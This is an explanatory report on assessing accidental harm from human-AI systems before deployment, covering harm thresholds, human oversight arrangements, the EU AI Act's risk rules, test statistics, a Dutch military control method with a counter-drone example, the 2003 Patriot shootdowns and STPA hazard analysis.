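# Assessing unintentional harm from human-AI systems before deployment

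## What is assessed, and in what order

Before an organisation deploys a human-AI system, it can assess what harm the system might cause by accident, how much of that harm is acceptable, and whether the chosen method of control keeps harm below that level. Aviation and medicine have assessed older kinds of automation this way for decades, but the practice is newer and much less settled for AI.

Partly automated cars are an everyday example. The software steers and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Few people can watch a machine for long without losing focus. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that when the US road safety regulator investigated crashes involving such cars, it found that in many of them the software had handed control back less than one second before impact. Neither the carmaker nor the driver wanted the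 crash. Testing the software or the driver alone could easily miss the problem, because it arises in the handover between them.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines harm as any undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the outcome of a mission. Harm is unintentional when neither the system's developer nor its user meant to cause it. Risk combines the severity of a harmful event with its probability.

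"Hazard" is the least settled of these terms. Kapusta and colleagues follow a US military standard and define it as any real or potential condition that can lead to harm. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, defines it more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her definition to AI. In the car, the hazard is that the software is driving and the driver is not looking. This does no harm on an empty road, but someone may die when a truck crosses. The narrow definition is more useful because the carmaker cannot control the truck but can do something about the driver's attention.

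The assessment therefore covers more than the software. Dobbe treats an AI system as technical parts, people and institutions together, and safety as a property of the whole. Here, "human-AI system" likewise means the people, the AI and the working arrangements between them, taken as one unit. Its operating context is the specific place, task, users and conditions in which it will work. A system that is safe in one context may be dangerous in another, even if its code is unchanged.

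### Three routes to unintentional harm

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived six mechanisms of harm from over 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms on a fresh random sample of 200 cases. Three of the mechanisms involve someone who intends harm and builds a system to do damage, misuses a system, or breaks into one. This report covers the other three, in which the harm is unintentional.

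Plain AI failure is the most common problem and played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

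Human oversight can fail too. The testing organisation ETS ran an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom and used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. That rate alone was reason to stop the process, but the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann attributes this largely to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

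People defer to a system for legal as well as psychological reasons, and training against automation bias would not remove the legal ones. NarxCare, a tool that scores American patients for their risk of opioid misuse, formally leaves the decision to the doctor. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors who are afraid of losing their licences rely on the score, and some patients in real pain don't get the drugs they need.

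The remaining route is integration harm, in which the AI does its job but using it in a particular setting causes harm. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted store traffic, which left workers with constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied widely. Chicago police installed a system that detects gunshots by sound. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and a 2024 evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach ordinary emergency callers. Testing how well the detector recognises gunfire would not reveal this delay.

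These proportions are rough. The database is built from press reports, so Hoffmann suspects that it undercounts integration harm, which is less newsworthy. One incident can also involve several mechanisms, and Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional when the motive was unclear. Still, two of the three routes lie mostly outside the software, and an assessment that measures only the model's accuracy will miss them.

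### The assessment as a loop

Suppose a warehouse wants to run a self-driving forklift on a floor where people also pick goods from the shelves. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.) The assessment goes like this:

1. Describe the operating context: which aisles, which shifts, how many pickers, how experienced they are, how good the light is.
2. List the harms and the hazards that lead to them. The forklift could hit a picker or drop a load. Pickers might also start to rush to keep up with it.
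3. Agree a harm threshold, the level of harm above which the forklift may not go into service.
4. Choose a control approach, meaning the way people will keep the forklift's behaviour acceptable.
5. Verify and validate: check the forklift against its written specification, then check that it does what the warehouse needs in real use.
6. If harm stays below the threshold, deploy. If it does not, change something and go round again.

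The second step is hard because most of the harms on the list have not happened yet. In a framework for classifying AI harms, CSET separates harms that have occurred from "probable" ones, where a deployed system has a known weakness, and "implied" ones, where evidence from elsewhere gives reason to expect harm. Speculative harms are a further category and depend on systems or conditions that do not exist. Before deployment, the evidence is mostly for implied harms. CSET's example is a 2020 study in which researchers trained a diagnostic AI on widely used X-ray datasets and found that it underdiagnosed some groups of patients. The researchers had not examined any product in use, but anyone about to deploy a product trained on the same data would have good reason to put underdiagnosis on the list. Some methods also turn the list into a harm model that software can use in calculations.

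The order matters most at the third step, because a team that sees the test results before setting a threshold can always find one that the system meets. At the sixth step, the team can respond to a failed test by changing almost anything, including the software, the training, and the layout of the aisles. It can even change the context, for example by running the forklift only at night, when no pickers are on the floor. But it should not raise the threshold to fit the result.

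Assessment continues after deployment. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that runs from governance through to operation. Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance depend on continued checking, because software updates and changed surroundings can invalidate an earlier result. They also want the developer to document the argument for deployment and its evidence, in what other industries call a safety case.

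### Passing verification and failing validation

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe verification as comparing the real system's behaviour with its specification, and validation as establishing that the specification captures what stakeholders want. In practice, validation also means trying the finished system in real use, because gaps in a specification are hard to spot on paper.

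A fatal crash in 2016 shows that a system can meet its design and still be unsafe in use. A Tesla Model S was driving on its Autopilot feature near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. Dobbe quotes the US crash investigators, who found that the control system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing its path. On this point the system met its design, so a check against that design would have found no fault. The investigators also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer warned against. Because trucks cross highways and drivers look away, a system built to that design was not good enough for the roads on which people used it.

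Machine learning makes verification awkward. A programmer who writes a braking rule can compare the car's behaviour with that rule, but when a developer trains a network on a million road scenes, the specification is only implicit in the choice of data and training objective. Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone is supposed to verify against in that case. One partial answer is to write down limits that the system must never cross, such as a maximum speed near people, and to verify those. Validation has to cover the rest.

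### Where the human sits

Control approaches differ in when people exercise control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines the two best-known approaches. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors its status and gives guidance, which suits work too fast for a person to approve each step.

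With a human before the loop, people set the rules and limits in advance, and the system then acts within them without further approval. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that human control extends over time and includes what people decide beforehand as well as what they do in the moment.

In the warehouse, a human in the loop would approve every aisle crossing. A human on the loop would watch several forklifts on a screen with a stop button at hand. A human before the loop would set a rule that no forklift enters an aisle with a person in it, and would not supervise the forklifts afterward.

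Each arrangement fails in its own way. The ETS reviewers were in the loop and approved far too much. Drivers of partly automated cars are on the loop and stop watching. Kroll and Berzins list other causes of failure, drawn from research on supervisors of automated systems, such as confusing interfaces, fatigue from too many alarms, and skills that fade for lack of practice. Rules fixed in advance fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Explaining the AI's output and teaching people about AI are obvious remedies for inattention, but they are unreliable. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations worsened people's biases in some cases, and in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it too much and made less accurate decisions.

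So an assessor cannot just assume that the human will catch errors. If the forklift makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 crossings and the supervisor catches nine in ten, dangerous crossings fall to 1 in 10,000. But this holds only if the supervisor catches nine in ten of the mistakes this forklift makes, including in the sixth hour of a shift. If most of them happen in a dark corner where the supervisor's camera also works poorly, the true rate may be much closer to 1 in 1,000.

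### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is an absolute rate, such as fewer than one collision in 1,000 crossings. It gives a clear pass or fail, but it is easy to set badly because the number of collisions also depends on how much the system is used. A forklift that makes 200 crossings a day and collides once in every 1,000 will hit something every five days on average.

Another option is to require that the system be no worse than present practice. Assessors can express this as a risk ratio, the probability of a harmful event with the system divided by its probability without it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means half the risk. With this approach, nobody has to say how many injuries are acceptable in the abstract. But the warehouse needs good records of how often human drivers hit people now, which many workplaces don't have. Setting the limit at 1 also treats today's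 level of harm as acceptable, and harm can shift from one group to another without changing the ratio.

The third kind, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law. The operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This standard sets no numerical limit, so a test alone cannot show that the risk is low enough. The operator has to show which further measures were available and why it left them out. The standard works best alongside an absolute limit, since otherwise a very dangerous system could pass because making it safer is expensive.

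All three leave some residual risk, the risk that remains after every chosen safeguard is in place. Kapusta and colleagues say nobody can establish that an AI system is entirely risk-free, so they use their framework to assess whether the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written most of this loop into law. The European Commission's *Article 9* page (text as of 27 July 2026) requires every high-risk AI system to have a risk management system, a "continuous iterative process" that runs for the AI system's whole life. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must estimate those risks for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add what they learn from monitoring after release. They must then first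 design the risks out as far as is technically feasible, then control what remains, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that will use the system.

Providers must test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This makes the third step of the loop, setting the number before the test, a legal requirement. The article also requires residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall, so a low average does not make up for one unacceptable hazard. It gives no figures and does not say who judges what is acceptable. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may well not cover an employer's harsh use of a sound scheduling tool.

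The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

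Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. A company that wants to set its probabilistic thresholds early must therefore work out for itself what makes them defensible.

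### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the warehouse's threshold is 1 dangerous crossing in 1,000, and the forklift has completed a series of test crossings, none of them dangerous. How many crossings must the series include to show that the forklift meets the threshold?

Call the true failure rate p. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

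(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 (slightly lower without the rounding). Statisticians call this the rule of three. A forklift with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 crossings would complete 3,000 without a failure only about one time in twenty. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the warehouse would need 300,000 crossings without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

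Repeating the cycle of testing and fixing weakens the result further. If the team changes the software after a failure, the old trials no longer count and testing must start again. Each new attempt is also another opportunity to pass by chance. A forklift with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 40% chance of completing at least one clean run of 3,000 trials in ten separate attempts, even if the fixes between attempts do nothing.

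The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating each of 100 situations 30 times gives 3,000 trials. But if the forklift behaves the same way every time it meets the same situation, the test contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the limit is 3 in 100.

Above all, the testers must sample trials from the situations that will occur in real use, in the same proportions. Suppose they run all 3,000 crossings by day, with experienced pickers, and see no failures, but a tenth of real crossings happen at night, when the forklift fails once in 50. Even if it never fails by day, its overall failure rate is 1 in 500, twice the threshold, and the tests would not reveal this. Kroll and Berzins consider some gap between tests and real use unavoidable, because finite data cannot cover the unbounded range of events in a physical environment. They expect performance in real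 use to fall below the test estimates.

The people in the trials should also be representative of those in service. A supervisor who is twenty minutes into a shift and knows it is a test poorly represents the supervisors who will work with the system after deployment. Testers should add deliberately difficult situations, which are a good way to find failures. But they cannot estimate the failure rate in service from those trials unless they know how often each situation will arise and weight the results to match.

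## A Dutch method for military AI and its counter-drone example

Weapons exist to do harm, so an assessment of military AI has to separate the harm its users intend from unintended harm. TNO, the Dutch national organisation for applied scientific research, has proposed a method for this. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, presented it as the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop (STFL) at a summit that the Dutch government hosted in The Hague. Heijnen and colleagues expanded it in 2024 and renamed it the Socio-Technical Feedback Loop (SOTEF).

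The aim is meaningful human control, the idea that people should remain in control of an AI system and morally responsible for what it does. Governments agree on broad principles but have no common definition. TNO's researchers propose a procedure for working out what control requires for one system in one context, rather than a definition that fits every weapon. They intend it mainly for systems with a high risk of unintentional harm.

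### From the stakeholder team to deployment

The procedure starts with a team of lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations. A formal body, probably the government, chooses who must take part, and every member has the authority to make decisions. The team receives a specific system and context, and first assesses all the unintentional harm that the people and the AI could cause there.

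The next step is to write down the mission's goals and the values that apply. Armed forces rarely do this today. They set constraints such as rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire, and leave the people on the mission to do much of the weighing of goals against harm. Elands and colleagues want that weighing done beforehand and consider it the legislator's responsibility.

The team then decides whether the system needs a harm model, a representation of those values and goals that the system can follow. Next, the team carries out verification and validation, for example in simulation, to check whether the chosen approach keeps unintentional harm below an acceptable level in a large number of situations. It also checks whether the system interprets its observations correctly and finds the best available solutions. If the team concludes that people have meaningful control,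 it can declare the system fit for initial deployment on the specified mission. Otherwise it goes back and makes changes. Periodic checks continue for as long as the system is in use.

The acceptable level of harm follows from the goals and values, so in principle the team knows this threshold before it sees any test results.

### Four loops, from law to mission

These phases are part of a larger structure of four nested loops. The governance loop is the slowest and produces laws, policies and principles. The design loop divides the work between the people and the AI. The development loop builds the system, trains its users and tests them together. The operation loop covers actual use. (In 2023 the development loop was called configuration. In the 2024 version, configuration means tailoring a finished system to a mission and is part of the operation loop.) Each loop sets limits for the faster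 ones inside it, and experience from the inner loops can prompt another pass through the outer ones.

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented system, RivalReveal, that guards the gate of a military base in a city. Attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate and accelerate at the last moment, leaving guards no time to react. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns that shoot automatically within a set zone once a guard gives the order. The main hazard is that bystanders or base personnel may be in the zone. The guard may also misidentify a car.

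Suppose the guns fire on a family's car. If the guard had too little practice, better training within the operation loop may be enough. If the display made the car look like an attacker's, the designers have to change it. But if no guard could tell a family's car from an attacker's in the time available, the governance loop has to reopen so that people can decide whether to use such guns in a city at all.

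Developers must not make moral decisions in the development loop. If the design does not specify how much risk to bystanders is tolerable, the programmer should send the question back, because settling it in the code would bypass everyone with a mandate to decide.

The 2024 chapter also lists 15 methods of control, from fencing off the area where the AI works to letting an operator take over remotely. Eleven of them need more than a day to take effect, and only two work in under ten seconds, so people at the gate exercise nearly all their control before the attack begins. One method, a ban on using an AI system in urban areas, would have ruled out RivalReveal.

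### When simple rules are enough

A harm model can be as simple as a list of rules. Elands and colleagues think rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system in a bounded context, and give the example of Goalkeeper, a gun that Dutch warships use against incoming missiles at close range. For more complex situations that stay close to what the designers expected, they recommend methods that improve how people and the AI work together, such as usability engineering.

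The hard cases are complex and too fast for human approval, such as an attack by more missiles or drones than a crew can handle. The team then has to compare the risk that an AI system may act on an incomplete version of human values with the risk that people may die without it. If the team chooses a human-before-the-loop approach, it must state its values as explicitly as possible in a mathematical harm model, because nobody will be there to make up for what the model leaves out.

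A model of this kind might resemble the one in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025), which was built for attacks on an enemy's AI systems. One of its rules calls for measures to reduce civilian harm when the probability of that harm is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe". An auditor can trace exactly which values triggered the rule, but a reader may well wonder why a 70% chance of severe harm would not trigger it. Maathuis and Cools demonstrated the model on one virtual case, a cyberattack that could also disrupt hospitals. This shows that the rules can represent such a case, but not that 0.75 is the right threshold.

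### The counter-drone example

TNO's main example takes place at a United Nations compound during a civil war. Villagers are walking towards the compound to escape insurgents when its radar detects dozens of small drones carrying grenades. The commander starts the counter-drone system. A drone shot down above the villagers could kill them, so she launches an observation drone and uses its video to pick targets that are not above people. The soldiers and staff are in less danger because they can shelter in armoured buildings.

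Then the video disappears from her screen. She can keep firing without knowing where the refugees are, or cease fire and let the drones attack the compound. She can also switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. In that mode, the system still receives data from the observation drone and is designed not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

Elands and colleagues reject the first option because of the danger to the refugees. Ceasing fire looks tolerable only at first, because the refugees will soon reach the compound and cannot find shelter there immediately. The commander therefore chooses the automatic option.

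The example contains no numbers. The ones below are invented and serve only to show how a harm model could compare the options:

- Twenty armed drones are approaching.
- Firing by hand without video, the crew shoots down 18, a quarter of them above refugees.
- On automatic, the system shoots down 14. It misjudges where people are in 5% of these cases and hits a drone above refugees.
- Each drone shot down above refugees kills or injures two of them on average.
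- Each drone that gets through causes 0.02 casualties in the armoured buildings. It also causes one casualty among the refugees if all of them have reached the compound, half as many if half have, and so on.

Let *a* be the share of refugees who have arrived. To keep the sum simple, the risk to people on the road stays constant. The expected number of casualties is then:

- Fire by hand: 18 × 0.25 × 2 + 2 × (0.02 + *a*) = 9.04 + 2*a*
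- Cease fire: 20 × (0.02 + *a*) = 0.4 + 20*a*
- Automatic: 14 × 0.05 × 2 + 6 × (0.02 + *a*) = 1.52 + 6*a*

| Expected casualties (invented numbers) | No refugees at the compound | 10% there | 50% there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire by hand | 9.0 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Cease fire | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Automatic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

Ceasing fire is the best choice while all the refugees are on the road, but automatic operation is better once more than 8% of them have arrived.

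That switching point depends heavily on the inputs. If the system misjudges where people are in 15% of cases instead of 5%, the commander should hold fire until 28% have arrived. Testers can estimate this error rate, but by the rule of three they would need about 60 trials without an error to support a figure below 5%. The trials would also have to resemble a crowd on the move during an attack. Other inputs are moral judgments, which no test can show to be correct. For example, the calculation gives equal weight to a refugee hit by the compound's own fire and one hit by an insurgent's grenade. If the stakeholder team gives twice as much weight to a refugee hit by the compound's own fire, the switching point moves to 18%.

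The example also shows that the method mixes two different standards. During validation, harm has to stay below an acceptable level, but in the scenario the commander tries to minimise total harm. With half the refugees at the compound, automatic is clearly the best option and still results in 4.5 casualties. It may be the right choice for a commander under attack, but a stakeholder team can't judge from this whether the system was good enough to send there.

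At the end of the scenario, insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and the commander has to decide whether to send the observation drone there and stop countering the drones. The harm model above has no term for rockets. Elands and colleagues say the team should extend the model if it can, and that a human operator must take over when the model does not cover the situation. But the commander switched to automatic because she could no longer see the refugees, and taking over would return her to the two options she had already turned down.

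### What the method leaves open

TNO's researchers give no numerical threshold, do not say how many situations count as "a large number", and report no trials. In 2023 they described the method as "still heavily under research". Not prescribing one threshold for every weapon is reasonable, since a risk that is tolerable at a besieged compound may be intolerable elsewhere. But the method also does not require each team to write down its own threshold before testing starts, although it could.

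Much therefore depends on the team, and Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no established body exists to judge whether a team adequately represents the people affected. They also give no rule for handling disagreements between members, although the developer of a weapon and an organisation that campaigns against it could both have a mandate to decide. The refugees in the example, who have the most to lose, are the least likely to be on the team. Heijnen and colleagues list citizens in a mission area among the groups they still need to learn how to involve. They also concede that the method relies on ideals of cooperation and openness that people rarely live up to, and that some stakeholders will lack time and money or fear being co-opted.

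In 2024 the TNO team was working out the method on realistic use cases. Related work since then has produced requirements and scenarios, but these are not trials of the loop. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* draws on a NATO research group that included two of the TNO researchers. The group turned human control into sample requirements that engineers could test. For example, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act, where the brackets mark a value that each project still has to fill in. Such requirements are a useful step, because an empty bracket in a contract is harder to overlook than a vague principle.

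The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a working group's story that resembles TNO's example, but from the attacker's side. A drone operator expects jamming to cut her signal, so she lets the AI make the final approach to an enemy vehicle. The AI cannot distinguish friend from foe, and she cannot abort once the connection drops. The drone hits the right vehicle, but a story is not evidence of how often a real drone would. The group concludes that commanders must settle the rules beforehand.

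Testing may be the harder problem. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, a 2024 summary, reports significant gaps in the ability to test teams of people and machines reliably. Schipper (2025) used three policy documents and eleven interviews to study a different framework for human oversight of autonomous weapons in the Dutch army, and noted that its effectiveness in military settings was also untested.

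### Four properties of meaningful human control

Researchers at Delft University of Technology approached the problem by asking what a system under meaningful human control would look like. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from two conditions in the philosophical literature, which Heijnen and colleagues also use. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation (tracking). And at least one person who designs or uses it must understand both how it works and the moral significance of its effects (tracing). From these they derive four properties:

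1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate, and the AI stays inside it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility.
4. It is possible to link what the AI does to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility.

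The first property extends the car industry's concept of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, people can use a hammer as a weapon, but they ought not to.

Explicit technical and moral domains would strengthen TNO's example. The technical domain of the counter-drone system might be small drones within a certain range. The moral domain could add that the automatic mode may run only while the system has current information about where people are. If the commander then sends the observation drone to the village, the automatic mode has to stop, even if a calculation of expected harm favours leaving it on. TNO's method already ties approval to a specific context, but with an explicit domain the commander would also know when she has left it.

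It would not supply the missing threshold. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree and some of what matters is hard to measure. Designers could attach probabilistic guarantees to a system's outcomes, but the researchers doubt these guarantees would always hold in the real world. They want people to judge when a system may leave its domain, which again requires someone with the time and information to do so.

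### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, shows what can happen when nobody acts on the results of an assessment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

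Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and the Army reused the control logic without fully grasping how much that difference mattered.

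The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq justified. The aircraft did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace.

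According to the British account, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could recheck the target before firing. This change helped cause the next deaths. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and a tactical director at battalion level ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18. In TNO's terms, commanders had made a repair in the operation loop without checking it against the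 design. The Delft group's framework would describe the director and the system as having incompatible representations of "ready".

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, which was to react quickly and trust the system. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The third Delft property is meant to prevent this mismatch, in which people have more responsibility for an outcome than ability to control it.

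The Army had plenty of warning. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles. The friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption.

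Hawley gives several reasons why the problem persisted. Test organisations treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. Officials often dismissed human mistakes in tests as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. Major tests also came so late in development that little time or money remained for a redesign. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent, and it then cut both the training and the experience level of its crews. In a 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

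A numerical threshold might have helped, but only if the Army had chosen the right one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. The same two shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Patriot would therefore have met a limit of one loss per 10,000 sorties but not a limit of one wrongful engagement in 20. The rate per sortie measures the danger to a pilot on an average flight, but a crew prompted to fire needs to know the rate per engagement.

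TNO's stakeholder team could have addressed part of this, since it would have had the power to refuse deployment and a duty to reassess Patriot when its mission changed. After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications, while the Air Force took over the authority to fire. Yet when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent". The request to release the software barely addressed the human performance problems. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

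## Listing harms in advance with hazard analysis

A stakeholder team can set limits only on harms that somebody has thought of. Engineers call the systematic search for possible harms hazard analysis. One of the main methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. Engineers have mostly used it on aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems widely recognized as dangerous. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it to machine learning in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) and tried it on three AI systems.

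### The steps of STPA

1. Name the losses and the hazards. A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values. Besides deaths and injuries, Rismani and colleagues include losses of privacy, justice or reputation, and they advise listing no more than ten. The analyst then draws a boundary around the part of the system that its designers can control, and lists the hazards inside it.
2. Draw who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. It sends control actions to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. Each controller also has a model of the thing it controls, which for a person is a mental model and may be wrong.
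3. Find the unsafe control actions. For every control action in the diagram, the analyst works out the conditions in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely. Common reasons are missing feedback and a wrong mental model.

The analyst then turns the scenarios into safety requirements, and repeats the analysis when the system changes.

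The third step uses a checklist. A control action can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The table applies the checklist to two control actions from the study. The first comes from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Before training, an automatic filter deletes outliers, people whose records look unusual. The second comes from a system being developed at a Dutch hospital to warn of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection in premature babies. The software raises an alarm when the risk is high, and a physician decides whether to order a blood test.

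| Type of unsafe action | Filter deletes outliers | Physician orders a blood test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | Too many outliers stay in the data | An infected baby gets no test |
| Given wrongly | The filter deletes too many records | A healthy baby gets a needless test |
| Wrong time or order | The filter runs before anyone has dealt with missing values | The test comes too late or too early |
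| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The filter keeps deleting data while the system is in use | Does not apply to a single order |

All four filter errors lead to the same hazard, a poor training dataset. Testing the filter's code might not reveal them. For example, a filter can work exactly as its programmer intended but run too early.

The loss scenarios give reasons for the apparent human errors in the physician's column. A physician may fail to order a test because the alarm came late or not at all, making the baby seem to be at low risk. The system may have raised so many false alarms that the physician now ignores them. Or the physician may not understand what set the alarm off. Each cause needs a different remedy, and telling physicians to be more careful would do little about any of them.

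COMPAS is a clearer example of missing feedback. A judge who enters the wrong information still gets a score, with no sign of the error. A safety requirement could be that the program must check the entries before it returns a score.

The diagram can also show that a person has less control than their job title suggests. Physicians who can ignore the sepsis alarm sit at the top of the diagram, and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use the alarm, Rismani and colleagues place the software above them. American doctors who must consult NarxCare before prescribing are in a similar position.

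### Three trial analyses

Besides the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues analysed an insulin pump whose software learns each patient's dose by trial and error, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. They divided each case into three parts, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it.

For the image generators, the lead author found 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in building the model into a product and 9 in an artist's use of it. Analyzing each part took 10 to 12 hours, in addition to eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Many of the problems arose between teams. In one scenario, the team responsible for ethical requirements is overloaded and delivers its filtering rules late, so the product team goes ahead with old filters.

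The sepsis analysis listed 33 unsafe control actions across its three parts. The analysis of the insulin device itself listed 17, all functional failures such as a wrong dose or a faulty glucose reading. Its diagram also showed that patients could not send feedback directly to the pump or its software.

The lead author checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and students on a graduate course tried the written guideline. This is decent evidence that people can apply STPA to machine learning, but much weaker evidence that the hazard lists are good. No second team analysed the same systems independently, and neither medical system was in ordinary clinical use, so there was no record of real harm to compare with the lists.

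### When no part has failed

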